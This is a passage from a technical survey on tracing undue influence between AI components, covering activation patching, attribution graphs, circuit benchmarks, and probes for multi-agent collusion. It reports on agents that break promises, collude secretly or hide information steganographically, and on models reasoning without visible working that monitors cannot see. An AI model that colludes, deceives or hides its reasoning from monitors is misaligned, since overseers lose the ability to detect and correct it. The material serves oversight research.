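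Labels can also encode permission directly. In the matched cases of Ahad and colleagues, influence scores looked more suspicious when a legitimate tool supplied Alice's account number. A rule that the payee must come from the user, while the account number may come from the record, allows that payment and blocks one to Mallory, no matter how strongly the record influenced either field.

But labels cannot show whether, or how much, a permitted source affected a decision. A fraudster's account number filed under Alice's name would pass a label check, just as it would pass the permission test. Costa and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never read the transaction's untrusted description, but it judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the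 amount was labeled trusted. Yet whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could cause the same change without violating the policy.

Labels also miss the influence of the planner's confident tone, because the draft's wording carries the same label as its figures. Detecting that influence still requires an intervention such as the framing test. Labels miss common causes too, such as a shared base model, because no data passes between the components.

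For the payment assistant, it makes sense to use labels first, to keep the record from determining the payee or causing an extra transfer. Replays can then focus on the routes of influence the labels don't block, such as the planner's wording and the reviewer's response to it.

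## Tracing influence between parts of one neural network

A planner and a reviewer can also be parts of one trained network. They then affect each other through activations, not through messages that a guard could label or a tester could rewrite. An analyst may first have to work out where one part ends and the other begins.

### Finding the parts

Graph clustering looks for parts in a network's weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats each neuron as a point and joins neurons in adjacent layers by an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. An algorithm then divides the neurons into groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) starts instead from how similar the neurons are, and scores a division with a standard measure from graph theory:

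Q = Σ over groups c of (e_c − a_c²)

Here e_c is the share of all edge strength that lies inside group c, and a_c is the share of edge ends attached to the group. The subtracted term is the share expected inside the group if the edges were wired at random. If two equal groups each contain 45% of the edge strength and the other 10% runs between them, Q is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than copies with the weights in each layer shuffled. The comparison with shuffled copies is more convincing because a few large weights, which shuffling preserves, can create clusters by chance. The networks were mostly image classifiers, so this is weak evidence about language models.

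A cluster of weights also may not match a function such as planning. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) found that the modularity score often fails to distinguish networks whose sub-functions are arranged quite differently, and that the score is 0 for every number of groups when the network is densely connected. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) warns that some algorithms return however many groups the analyst asks for, whether or not the network contains them. Clusters are therefore best treated as candidates for functional modules, which an analyst can test by ablating a cluster (removing its activations) and seeing which abilities disappear.

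Some language models have built-in divisions. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. A log of the router's choices records exactly which experts ran, but not what function each one serves. Training rewards the router for good predictions and does not tie experts to functions a person would name, such as planning or evaluating. Later layers also receive the experts' combined output.

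A designer can instead choose the boundary and train the network to match it. Gradient routing masks the training signal so that chosen examples update only a chosen region. Interchange intervention training copies a region's activations from one input into a run on another and trains the network to give the answer that a causal diagram predicts. A network can answer every ordinary test question correctly and still fail these swaps, as an undated Stanford AI Lab article on the method points out. Good performance is therefore no evidence that a network has the parts its designer intended. A designer who imposes a boundary by training also still needs to test for copies of a region's function elsewhere in the network.

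### Activation patching

Most language models are transformers, which are naturally divided into units smaller than a planner, such as attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the information at each token. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input.

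Activation patching replaces a component's activations with the values they take on another input. A much-studied test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt a and record the outcome Y(a). This is usually the logit (the model's raw score) for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one.
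2. Run the model on a comparison prompt a′, such as the same sentence with three different names, and save the activations of component M.
3. Run the model on a again with M's activations replaced by the saved ones, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Subtract the new outcome from the original one.

The result is the component's total effect on the outcome for this pair of prompts:

T(M) = Y(a) − Y(a, do(M = M(a′)))

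Interpretability papers usually call it the natural indirect effect, because it is the part of the prompt's effect that runs through M. Patching also works in the other direction. The analyst runs the comparison prompt and restores only M to its original value:

R(M) = Y(a′, do(M = M(a))) − Y(a′)

T(M) measures how much the model loses without M's original activations, and R(M) how much those activations can achieve alone.

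The comparison prompt partly determines what the test measures. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the example of replacing a name with a random one. The test then shows how the model chooses the right name over the random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

Patching can also put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, patch in a component's average activation over prompts about different countries, which may not match its activation on any single prompt. Mueller and colleagues favour activations from one real prompt, and the subnetworks they found this way scored better than those found with averages. They had expected this because they also used real activations to score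 the subnetworks. Real activations reduce the problem, but patching the plan for one invoice into a network that is processing another can still create a mismatch, as can holding tool outputs fixed in a replay.

### A planner, an evaluator and a shared world model

In path patching, the analyst changes what a component sends along one path at a time and holds the other components on that path at their original values. Lv and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, using 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two heads had by far the clearest direct effect on the right answer. Both attended mainly to the country's name and copied it to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

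The same method can separate permitted influence from undue influence. Suppose the payment assistant is one network with three parts. A planning part P proposes a transfer, a world model W forecasts its consequences, and an evaluating part E scores it. The designer wants E to score the transfer only on its forecast consequences. But E may also have learned to give higher scores when P's activations indicate strong commitment to the transfer, regardless of W's forecast.

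Let P and P′ be the planning part's activations on the original and comparison requests, and let E(p, w) be the evaluator's score when it receives p directly and w from the world model. The three effects are:

total = E(P, W(P)) − E(P′, W(P′))

direct = E(P, W(P)) − E(P′, W(P))

through the world model = E(P, W(P)) − E(P, W(P′))

Four runs supply all the values. The scores here are invented:

| Plan that reaches the world model | Plan that reaches the evaluator directly | Evaluator's score |
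|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.0 |
| Comparison | Comparison | 1.0 |
| Original | Comparison | 1.8 |
| Comparison | Original | 2.6 |

The total effect is 2.0, the direct effect is 1.2 and the effect through the world model's forecast is 0.4. The designer permits only the route through the forecast, so the direct effect is the one to investigate. The two effects add up to 1.6, 0.4 less than the total, because when one route is removed, the other partly compensates.

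A correlation between P and E would be much weaker evidence, because the world model could be a common cause of both. The analyst also has to patch the right tokens. Within one token's computation, earlier layers can influence only later ones, so a planning part in late layers can affect an evaluating part in early layers only through later tokens.

The test depends heavily on drawing the world model's boundary correctly. If part of the forecasting happens outside W, its effect on E will count as direct, and the test will wrongly flag a well-behaved planner. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an undated and partly speculative essay, argues that capable systems will tend to develop a single world model because a planner may need any fact for any goal. It acknowledges that evidence from existing models is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower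 in Rome, the model answered questions about the tower accordingly, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. If a model stores facts in scattered, one-way associations, there is no single W to hold fixed.

### Backup heads

Patching an important component can have almost no measurable effect, because another component takes over. The best-known example comes from the 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete the sentences about Mary and John. Some of these heads, called name movers, copy the right name into the answer. When the researchers who mapped the 26 heads ablated the name movers, other heads, called backup name movers, did more of the copying.

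Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain how this distorts patching. They prove that the two directions of patching differ by an interaction term:

T(M) = R(M) + INT(M)

INT(M) = Y(a) − Y(a′, do(M = M(a))) − Y(a, do(M = M(a′))) + Y(a′)

The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Restoring the strongest name mover alone raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Patching it in the original run lowered the difference by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. An analyst who patched only in the original run, the usual direction, would rank this head twelfth.

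Restoring components one at a time has the opposite weakness. The nine heads that help detect a repeated name all rank among the top 26 by T(M), but only one does by R(M), because the comparison prompt contains no repeated name for them to detect. Patching in both directions takes little extra effort and helps guard against both errors.

Even the two scores together do not predict what happens when several heads change at once. Ablating the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model slightly when the 26 are intact but push it towards the wrong name when the 26 are ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference. Not all heads labelled "backup" compensate for missing name movers. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name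 movers were present, while another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were absent.

One remedy is to stop the backup heads from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) patches a group of heads while pinning selected downstream components to their original values. Pinning raised the measured effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of the backup heads from 0.74 to 0.60, reversing which group appeared more important. In an automated search for important heads, however, pinning every eligible head gave worse results on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. On Qwen3, it made the chosen heads more specific to the task but worsened the other two measures of quality.

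For the planner and evaluator, it makes sense to patch P both with and without pinning. The pinned run shows whether P affects E by the suspected route. The unpinned run shows whether blocking that route would change the verdict, or whether the same influence would reach E by another route.

### Splitting an output into interaction terms

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, give a general way to separate what each input contributes alone from what inputs contribute together. For a function of two independent inputs, observed at x and y, the interaction is

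ω(x, y) = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + E[f(X, Y)]

The capital letters stand for values drawn from a reference distribution, such as the payments seen during testing. The interaction is what remains after accounting for the average output and each input's separate contribution.

Take f = xy, with independent inputs whose means are 1 and 2, and suppose the inputs are observed at 3 and 4. The output of 12 then splits into four terms:

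- The baseline is the average output, 1 × 2 = 2.
- The first input alone contributes (3 − 1) × 2 = 4.
- The second input alone contributes 1 × (4 − 2) = 2.
- The interaction contributes (3 − 1) × (4 − 2) = 4.

A method that scored one input at a time would leave a third of the output unexplained. It would leave even more unexplained for the reviewer that compares two currencies, because the whole difference between a verdict and the average approval rate is due to interaction. The interaction term in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* has the same form, but uses a single comparison prompt instead of averages. For the planner and evaluator, the term is 3.0 − 2.6 − 1.8 + 1.0 = −0.4, which is the difference between the total effect and the sum of the two routes' effects.

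MacLeod and colleagues also define an average version, which compares the mean output when the inputs are paired naturally with the mean when they are paired randomly. For f = xy, the average version is the ordinary covariance, so it is 0 for independent inputs, even though the interaction at 3 and 4 is 4. An analyst looking for one unusual payment needs the version for individual values.

The number of terms doubles with each added part, so ten parts have 1,024 terms, 45 of which are pairs. As a quicker check, MacLeod and colleagues suggest in a companion post ablating several heads together and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. A mismatch proves that some of the heads interact, but not which ones. A match could mean that no heads interact or that several interactions cancel out.

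### Could a new interaction reveal collusion?

The post proposes using these terms for oversight. An analyst would measure the interactions between a model's parts on data that people have checked thoroughly, then watch for new ones after deployment. A model that was deliberately deceiving its overseers might show a surprising interaction between the parts that reason about what the overseers will see. In the payment assistant, P and E might start to interact strongly only on payments that nobody would audit.

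Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this suggestion. The nearest experiment is probably in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They then fitted detectors to the models' internal states during correct answers to easy questions, and tested whether the detectors could identify use of the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

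The best detectors scored well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. With Llama, average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5, the score for guessing. Some detectors used the estimated effect of patching each attention head, but none used interactions between heads, and the models were following a bad rule rather than colluding. The results are therefore little evidence for or against the proposal, but they show that unusual internal activity is hard to rely on as a signal.

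*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the possible size of an interaction measured by patching grows with the distance between the original and comparison activations, so an unfamiliar but honest payment could produce a large new interaction. Results also depend on the choice of comparison prompt. In GPT-2 small, the two directions of patching ranked the heads almost identically when the comparison prompt swapped the two names (a rank correlation of 0.919), but much less similarly when it used three new names (0.509). A fair test would need honest payments as unusual as the collusive ones, with comparison prompts chosen in the same way for both.

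### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show how a model reached its output on a particular prompt. An analyst needs the model, the prompt and a set of transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to Gemma 3 4B, describes the result. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each layer and position, and the possible outputs. The strength of the edge from node s to node t is

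A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is how active s is and w is the weight of the linear route between them. The software removes very weak edges, and people interpret what remains.

Suppose a feature for "the planner has settled on this payee" has an activity of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature for "approve", so it contributes 1.0. If the approval feature receives 1.6 in total and the other known features supply 0.3, the remaining 0.3 is unexplained. Such remainders arise because transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly. Analysts assign these remainders to separate nodes called error nodes. An error node can carry influence, but nobody can tell what that influence represents. If most of the planner's effect on the evaluator ran through error nodes, the graph could not show whether the effect was legitimate.

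The calculation also holds fixed the attention patterns that the model used on this prompt. The graph can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one place rather than another. This is a serious gap for detecting undue influence, because the planning part could steer the evaluating part's attention away from a discrepancy in the invoice and the graph would not show that it had done so.

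To check a graph, an analyst suppresses or strengthens a feature in the original model and sees whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. A successful check supports only the edges it tests, and only for the prompt used. A missing edge is weak evidence that the influence is absent on other prompts, because different inputs activate different features.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) makes the method easier to use by providing an open library for training transcoders that span several layers and for building attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1, an image generator. In all six parts of the model tested, transcoders balanced accuracy against simplicity at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an older and more common way to extract features.

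### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about how the network works. The analyst supplies the network, a simple causal model, and an alignment that maps each variable in the model to activations in the network. The result, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions on which the network and the causal model produce the same output.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum in a particular neuron, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5 the stored sum should be 4, and on 4, 5, 6 it should be 9. The analyst runs the first input but replaces the neuron's activation with its value from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 14, which is 9 plus the 5 from the first input. The analyst repeats the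 test on many pairs of inputs because one match is only a single piece of evidence.

For the payment assistant, the analyst could use a causal model in which the plan affects the score only through the forecast. The analyst would copy the forecast from another payment into the current run and check whether the score changed to the one the causal model predicts for that forecast. If the scores systematically differed from the predictions, either the planner has another route to the evaluator or the analyst has aligned the forecast with the wrong activations. The second explanation is hard to rule out because a variable might correspond to any combination of activations, which makes the number of possible alignments enormous.

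Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding the alignment. The best was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the network's activations that behave like the variable. On multiple-choice science questions, the activations it found for the position of the right answer passed 84% to 88% of the tests at the best layer. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, the pass rate was only 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and 35% on Gemma 2 2B. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Forecasts and plans are less well defined than a carried digit, so alignments for them will probably be at least as hard to find.

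The benchmark also discards every example that the model gets wrong. This is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, but undue influence may occur mainly in those examples.

### Benchmark results and what they reward

A circuit is a subnetwork that an analyst proposes as the mechanism for a task. Mueller and colleagues measure how faithful a circuit is by patching everything outside it:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

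Here m is the preference for the right answer, and "empty" means that every component has been patched. A faithfulness of 1 means that m is the same for the circuit as for the whole model. The benchmark summarises faithfulness over many circuit sizes with two scores. One increases with faithfulness, even above 1, and the other decreases as faithfulness moves away from 1 in either direction.

In the original comparison, a fast, gradient-based approximation to patching performed best overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entries to a public contest improved on it by combining several methods and by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

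Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) then took first place with *Matryoshka attribution*, averaging 5.6 on the unlimited score against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a single ranking of components by training on circuits of every size at once. They acknowledge that the score is flawed because it has no upper limit, it gives most of its weight to large circuits, and even a random ranking earns about 0.25.

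*Slaying the Hydra* shows how much these flaws matter by testing the Matryoshka circuits on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, using the score that penalises distance from 1. They earned 1.0 of a possible 12 points, while circuits from the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, earned 9.1. The Matryoshka circuits often favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer, which are the ones a search for undue influence most needs to find.

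JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together, starting with large sets and shrinking them, and learns which heads belong in the most influential sets. The table compares it with other methods on five tasks and three models. The measures are how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves, how much the model loses when the circuit is patched, and how much of that loss is specific to the task. The scores give more weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

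| Method | Behaviour preserved | Loss when patched | Loss specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Gradient approximation | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Accounting for interactions brought almost no average gain over exact patching of single heads. JuntaLearner scored higher when the researchers chose a setting for each task, reaching 0.54 on task-specific loss, but they used those same scores to choose the settings. The larger benefit is speed on big models.

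### Circuits that reproduce successes but miss errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. On the sentences about Mary and John, four circuits for GPT-2 small agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. The rarity of errors does not fully explain this difference, because a gap also appeared on science questions where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors.

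The researchers recovered many of the missing influences, which were inside the network, by adding 63 combinations of attention head and token position to the original circuit. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the network's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

For detecting undue influence, this result matters more than a leaderboard position. A circuit for payment approval could score nearly perfectly on ordinary invoices and still leave out the route through which the planning part gets a bad transfer approved. An analyst should therefore build the test set around wrongful approvals and require the circuit to reproduce them.

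### The cost of patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component on each prompt. *Slaying the Hydra* reports that scoring every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B took 97 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 14 to 16 minutes for JuntaLearner. On the smaller models exact patching was faster, taking seconds to minutes. Exhaustive tests become impractical once they include interactions between components. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and so 523,776 pairs of heads, before counting larger groups, MLPs or individual connections.

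Gradient methods estimate all the individual effects in a few passes, so they are a sensible way to shortlist candidates for exact patching. They can miss a head that matters only in combination with others. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen discovery methods and six diagnostic tests in one library, which makes shortlists easier to compare.

Once an analyst has found the planning part, the world model and the evaluating part, separating the two routes takes only five runs for each pair of requests, the four in the table of scores and one to save the comparison activations. Most of the effort goes into finding the three parts and showing that nothing outside them does the same job.

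## Reading influence between separate models from their internal states

When the planner and the reviewer are separate models, patching and attribution graphs can trace influence inside each one but not from one to the other. A message, usually text, connects them. A tester can rewrite that text and replay the run to see whether the wording matters. This test does not show which part of the planner's internal state produced the wording, or how the reviewer's network responded to it.

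### What the text leaves out

A sender's text may not reveal the internal state that produced it. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents exchange messages and then choose whether to cooperate. An agent with a deceptive persona broke 83% of its promises to cooperate, compared with 1% for a neutral agent. Its activations when it made its decision differed according to what it intended. But classifiers trained on the words and word pairs in its private reasoning did no better than chance (0.50, where 1 is perfect, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.65). A stronger monitor might have found something in the text, since word counts are a crude way to analyze an argument and the interval is wide.

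Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what models do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best among the tested models. A planner with this ability could work out how to get a draft approved and write down only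 the draft.

A message can affect the agent that receives it in ways that have little to do with its content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* studies pairs of agents that repeatedly choose between two actions, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching between actions by 12.9 percentage points. Unrelated filler text lowered it by 7.4 points, and the same filler formatted as a message from the partner raised it by 8.2 points. Someone who tested only the real message would naturally attribute the whole effect to its content.

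An analyst with access to both models' activations can look for a state in the planner that does not appear in the text, and for a response in the reviewer that the text alone would not predict. Many operators lack this access. Companies that run open-weight models and providers checking their own models have it, but a customer who rents models from two providers usually does not.

### Probing several agents at once

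A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) used probes to detect secret collusion, in which some members of a team coordinate on a harmful action. Its benchmark, NARCBench, uses teams of four agents that share a base model. In half of the planned runs, two agents make a plan in a private channel before joining the others in a shared discussion.

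The researchers recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, from five layers near the middle of the network. They trained a probe to separate colluding agents from honest ones, which produced a direction d in the space of activations. Agent j's suspicion score is

s_j = z_j · d

where z_j is the agent's standardised activations. Because the monitor does not know which agents might be colluding, it has to combine all four agents' data into one number. Rose and colleagues compared five rules:

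- **Peak suspicion** takes the highest of the four scores.
- **Deception split** subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- **Asymmetry probe** feeds the scores' variance, range, mean and deception split to a second classifier.
- **Sorted concatenation** joins the agents' full activations in order of suspicion and trains a classifier on the result.
- **Activation alignment** ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, on average, across all pairs.

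Suppose four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.0. Peak suspicion is 2.0, and the deception split is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. If the second agent had scored 0.4, peak suspicion would still be 2.0, but the split would fall to 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Under simplified assumptions, both are likelihood-ratio tests, peak suspicion for one agent with a raised score and the split for a group of known size. No rule is known to be best in every case, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly their scores change.

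NARCBench has three settings. In CORE, the colluders try to steer votes in 50 committee decisions from 17 domains, such as medicine and finance. The researchers tested each domain with probes trained on the other 16. TRANSFER contains six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing. In STEGO, two agents playing a card game pass information through ordinary-looking conversation. The researchers used probes trained on CORE for both TRANSFER and STEGO, without retraining them.

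The table gives each rule's AUROC, the chance that the rule scores a random collusive run above a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | CORE, best rule | TRANSFER, best and worst rule | STEGO, best and worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88, 0.48 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.76 |
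| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72, 0.56 | 0.99, 0.40 |

The STEGO results are the strongest argument for using activations. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts guided by examples from CORE, caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games. But the best rule for TRANSFER varied by model, and an operator would have to choose a rule before knowing what kind of collusion to expect.

Detection is also weaker at the strict thresholds a working monitor needs. With Llama, the best rule caught 38% of the collusive TRANSFER runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10 of 10,000 payments involved collusion, a monitor this accurate would catch about 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. On STEGO, activation alignment caught every collusive game with no false alarms, but there were only 20 honest games, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

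Collusion was harder to detect in larger teams on TRANSFER. With Qwen, the AUROC for peak suspicion fell from 0.84 for two colluders among four agents to 0.51 for two among eight. On STEGO, the AUROC for all five rules stayed close to 1.00.

### Instructed and uninstructed collusion

The NARCBench colluders had instructions to collude, so a probe might detect traces of the instruction rather than the collusion. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the scenarios and confirmed that a probe trained on a random split of honest agents scored near chance. These checks rule out some accidental cues, but the probe could still be detecting the instruction.

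Collusion that nobody requested is a better test. Rose and colleagues used an existing environment in which two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug prevents them from sending enough text to verify it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted work that it could not check, and only 2 of those rounds contained any written sign of collusion. Sorted concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and activation alignment 0.64, while the other three rules performed no better than chance. Transfer was weak, although some of the 229 cases may have been poor judgement, which a collusion probe should not detect.

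The labels in NARCBench also make detection easier, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases by keeping a collusive run only if both colluders had coordinated and carried out the plan. Colluders who know about the monitor may behave differently. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which probes still ranked such runs well, but the share caught at a fixed threshold sometimes dropped sharply.

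The probes' main limit for causal analysis is that they do not show which agent influenced which. Rose and colleagues first give a causal definition of collusion, in which removing some message would have stopped an agent's harmful action. They then adopt a weaker definition that requires only communication and harmful actions, because a monitor cannot always rerun the agents. The causal test is possible in CORE, and they plan to run it. Until they do, a high score could also come from a common cause, such as two agents separately receiving the same bad instruction.

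### Whether the receiver uses the information

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the activations. A reviewer's network processes the whole draft, so its activations may well encode the planner's tone and the draft's length and language. A probe could detect all three even if none of them affected the verdict. To find out whether the reviewer uses the tone, a tester has to remove that information from the activations and check whether the verdicts change.

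The researchers behind *Cheap Talk* did this with agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They compared an agent's activations after messages that stressed mutual benefit with its activations after messages that put the sender first. The average difference gave a direction d of length 1. They balanced the comparison over the partner's previous action, so that d would not simply record what the partner had just done. Whenever an agent chose an action, they removed this component from its activations h:

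h′ = h − (h · d)d

They did not change how messages were written, and they let the rest of the game play out. A test that stopped after the first changed choice would miss any effect that builds up through the partner's replies.

Removing the direction had no clear effect up to layer 18 of 28, but removing it at layer 22 raised Qwen's rate of switching between actions from 6% to 70%. In Falcon 3 7B, removal at layer 20 raised the rate by 58 percentage points. Qwen was still confident in each choice but now tended to alternate between actions.

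These large effects show that the agents' play depends on this component, but not that the component is the specific route by which messages steady their behaviour. The researchers compared adding the direction with adding random directions of the same size, but they ran no such control for removal. A fair control would remove a different component that was equally prominent in the activations. The two kinds of message also favoured different actions, so the direction might represent "choose this action" rather than anything about mutual benefit.

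### Following a message into the receiver

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, use activation patching to connect a particular message to the activations it changes in the receiving model. They compare the receiver's scores for the possible answers across three runs. The receiver reads the original message in the first run, and in the second the message is missing or its words are shuffled. The third run repeats the second with selected activations replaced by those from the first.

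If the third run gives the same scores as the first, the selected activations are enough to reproduce the message's effect. The recovery ratio expresses this as

ρ = average effect of replacing the activations / average effect of the message

where both effects are changes in the score difference between two answers, measured from the second run. For example, if a draft raises the reviewer's preference for approval by 2.0 on average and the replaced activations raise it by 1.8, ρ is 0.9.

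On a question-answering dataset, replacing activations reproduced more than 96% of the answer changes that messages had caused in the receivers, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Activations from a different message reproduced 41% of the changes in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. The gap shows that the effect depends partly on the particular message, but a surprisingly large share of it does not seem to require that message's content.

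The 96% figure is partly expected, because Meng and colleagues replace whole activation vectors at several layers on the tokens that follow the message, and much of the message's influence on the answer likely passes through those tokens. The result locates the influence in the receiver but does not identify the features responsible. The experiment also starts from the finished message, so it does not trace anything back into the sender.

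### The full experiment

A complete test would start inside the planner. Suppose an analyst suspects that the planner's certainty about a payment sways the reviewer through something other than evidence. The analyst would set a certainty feature F in the planner to a chosen value, have the planner write the draft again, and give the new draft to the reviewer with everything else unchanged. The analyst would then record a feature G in the reviewer, such as its attention to the invoice, along with the verdict V. The total effect is

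E[V | do(F = high)] − E[V | do(F = normal)]

To measure how much of this effect depends on G, the analyst would send the high-certainty drafts again while holding G at the value it takes for the normal drafts. In an invented example, the reviewer approves 60% of normal drafts and 75% of high-certainty ones, but only 64% of high-certainty ones when G is held. Holding G therefore removes 11 of the 15 percentage points, and the other 4 come from influence that doesn't pass through G.

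The analyst would also need to change the planner by the same amount in a random direction, to check whether any disturbance has this effect. Each setting needs many drafts because the planner words them differently each time. The usual sample-size formula gives about 150 drafts per setting to detect a rise from 60% to 75%, and about 2,300 to detect one from 60% to 64%. High certainty may also lead the planner to cite better documents, so the analyst would have to separate the effect of tone from that of substance.

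Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment separately:

| Step | Closest test | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Change a feature in the sender | *Cheap Talk* removes a direction when agents choose actions | Change the feature while the sender writes its message |
| Regenerate the message | In *Cheap Talk*, later messages respond to the altered history | Regenerate a message directly from the altered state |
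| Measure the receiver's features | Meng and colleagues record and replace whole activation vectors | Identify the features that respond |
| Measure the receiver's decision | Meng and colleagues compare answers across matched runs | Do the same with messages from an altered sender |
| Judge whether the influence is permitted | Rose and colleagues label runs as collusive or honest | Judge each route from sender to receiver |

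Each step is feasible with open-weight models, and combining them seems to be mostly implementation work. The last step is harder because it requires a standard for which influence is undue, as well as a measurement of the influence.

### When agents exchange activations

Some systems have no message text to examine because one model passes its internal states directly to another. This is called latent communication, and it can preserve information that would be lost in text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) describes several designs. CIPHER sends averages of word representations, weighted by how likely the sender was to choose each word. LatentMAS passes on the sender's key-value cache, the stored results that a transformer's attention uses to refer back to earlier tokens. C2C trains a small network to translate one model's cache into a form another model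 can use.

If the payment assistant worked this way, the reviewer would receive the planner's state, and nobody could check a draft for leading language. A labeling system would have to mark the whole cache as untrusted if the planner had read the retriever's record. But the channel has a clear boundary where a tester can intervene. Zhang and Emu replace the latent message just before it enters the receiver and hold everything else fixed. They compare four conditions: the real message, no message, a message about another problem from the same test set, and a message that the receiver generates for itself with the same amount of computation.

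The comparison splits the channel's overall effect on accuracy into two parts:

real − none = (other problem − none) + (real − other problem)

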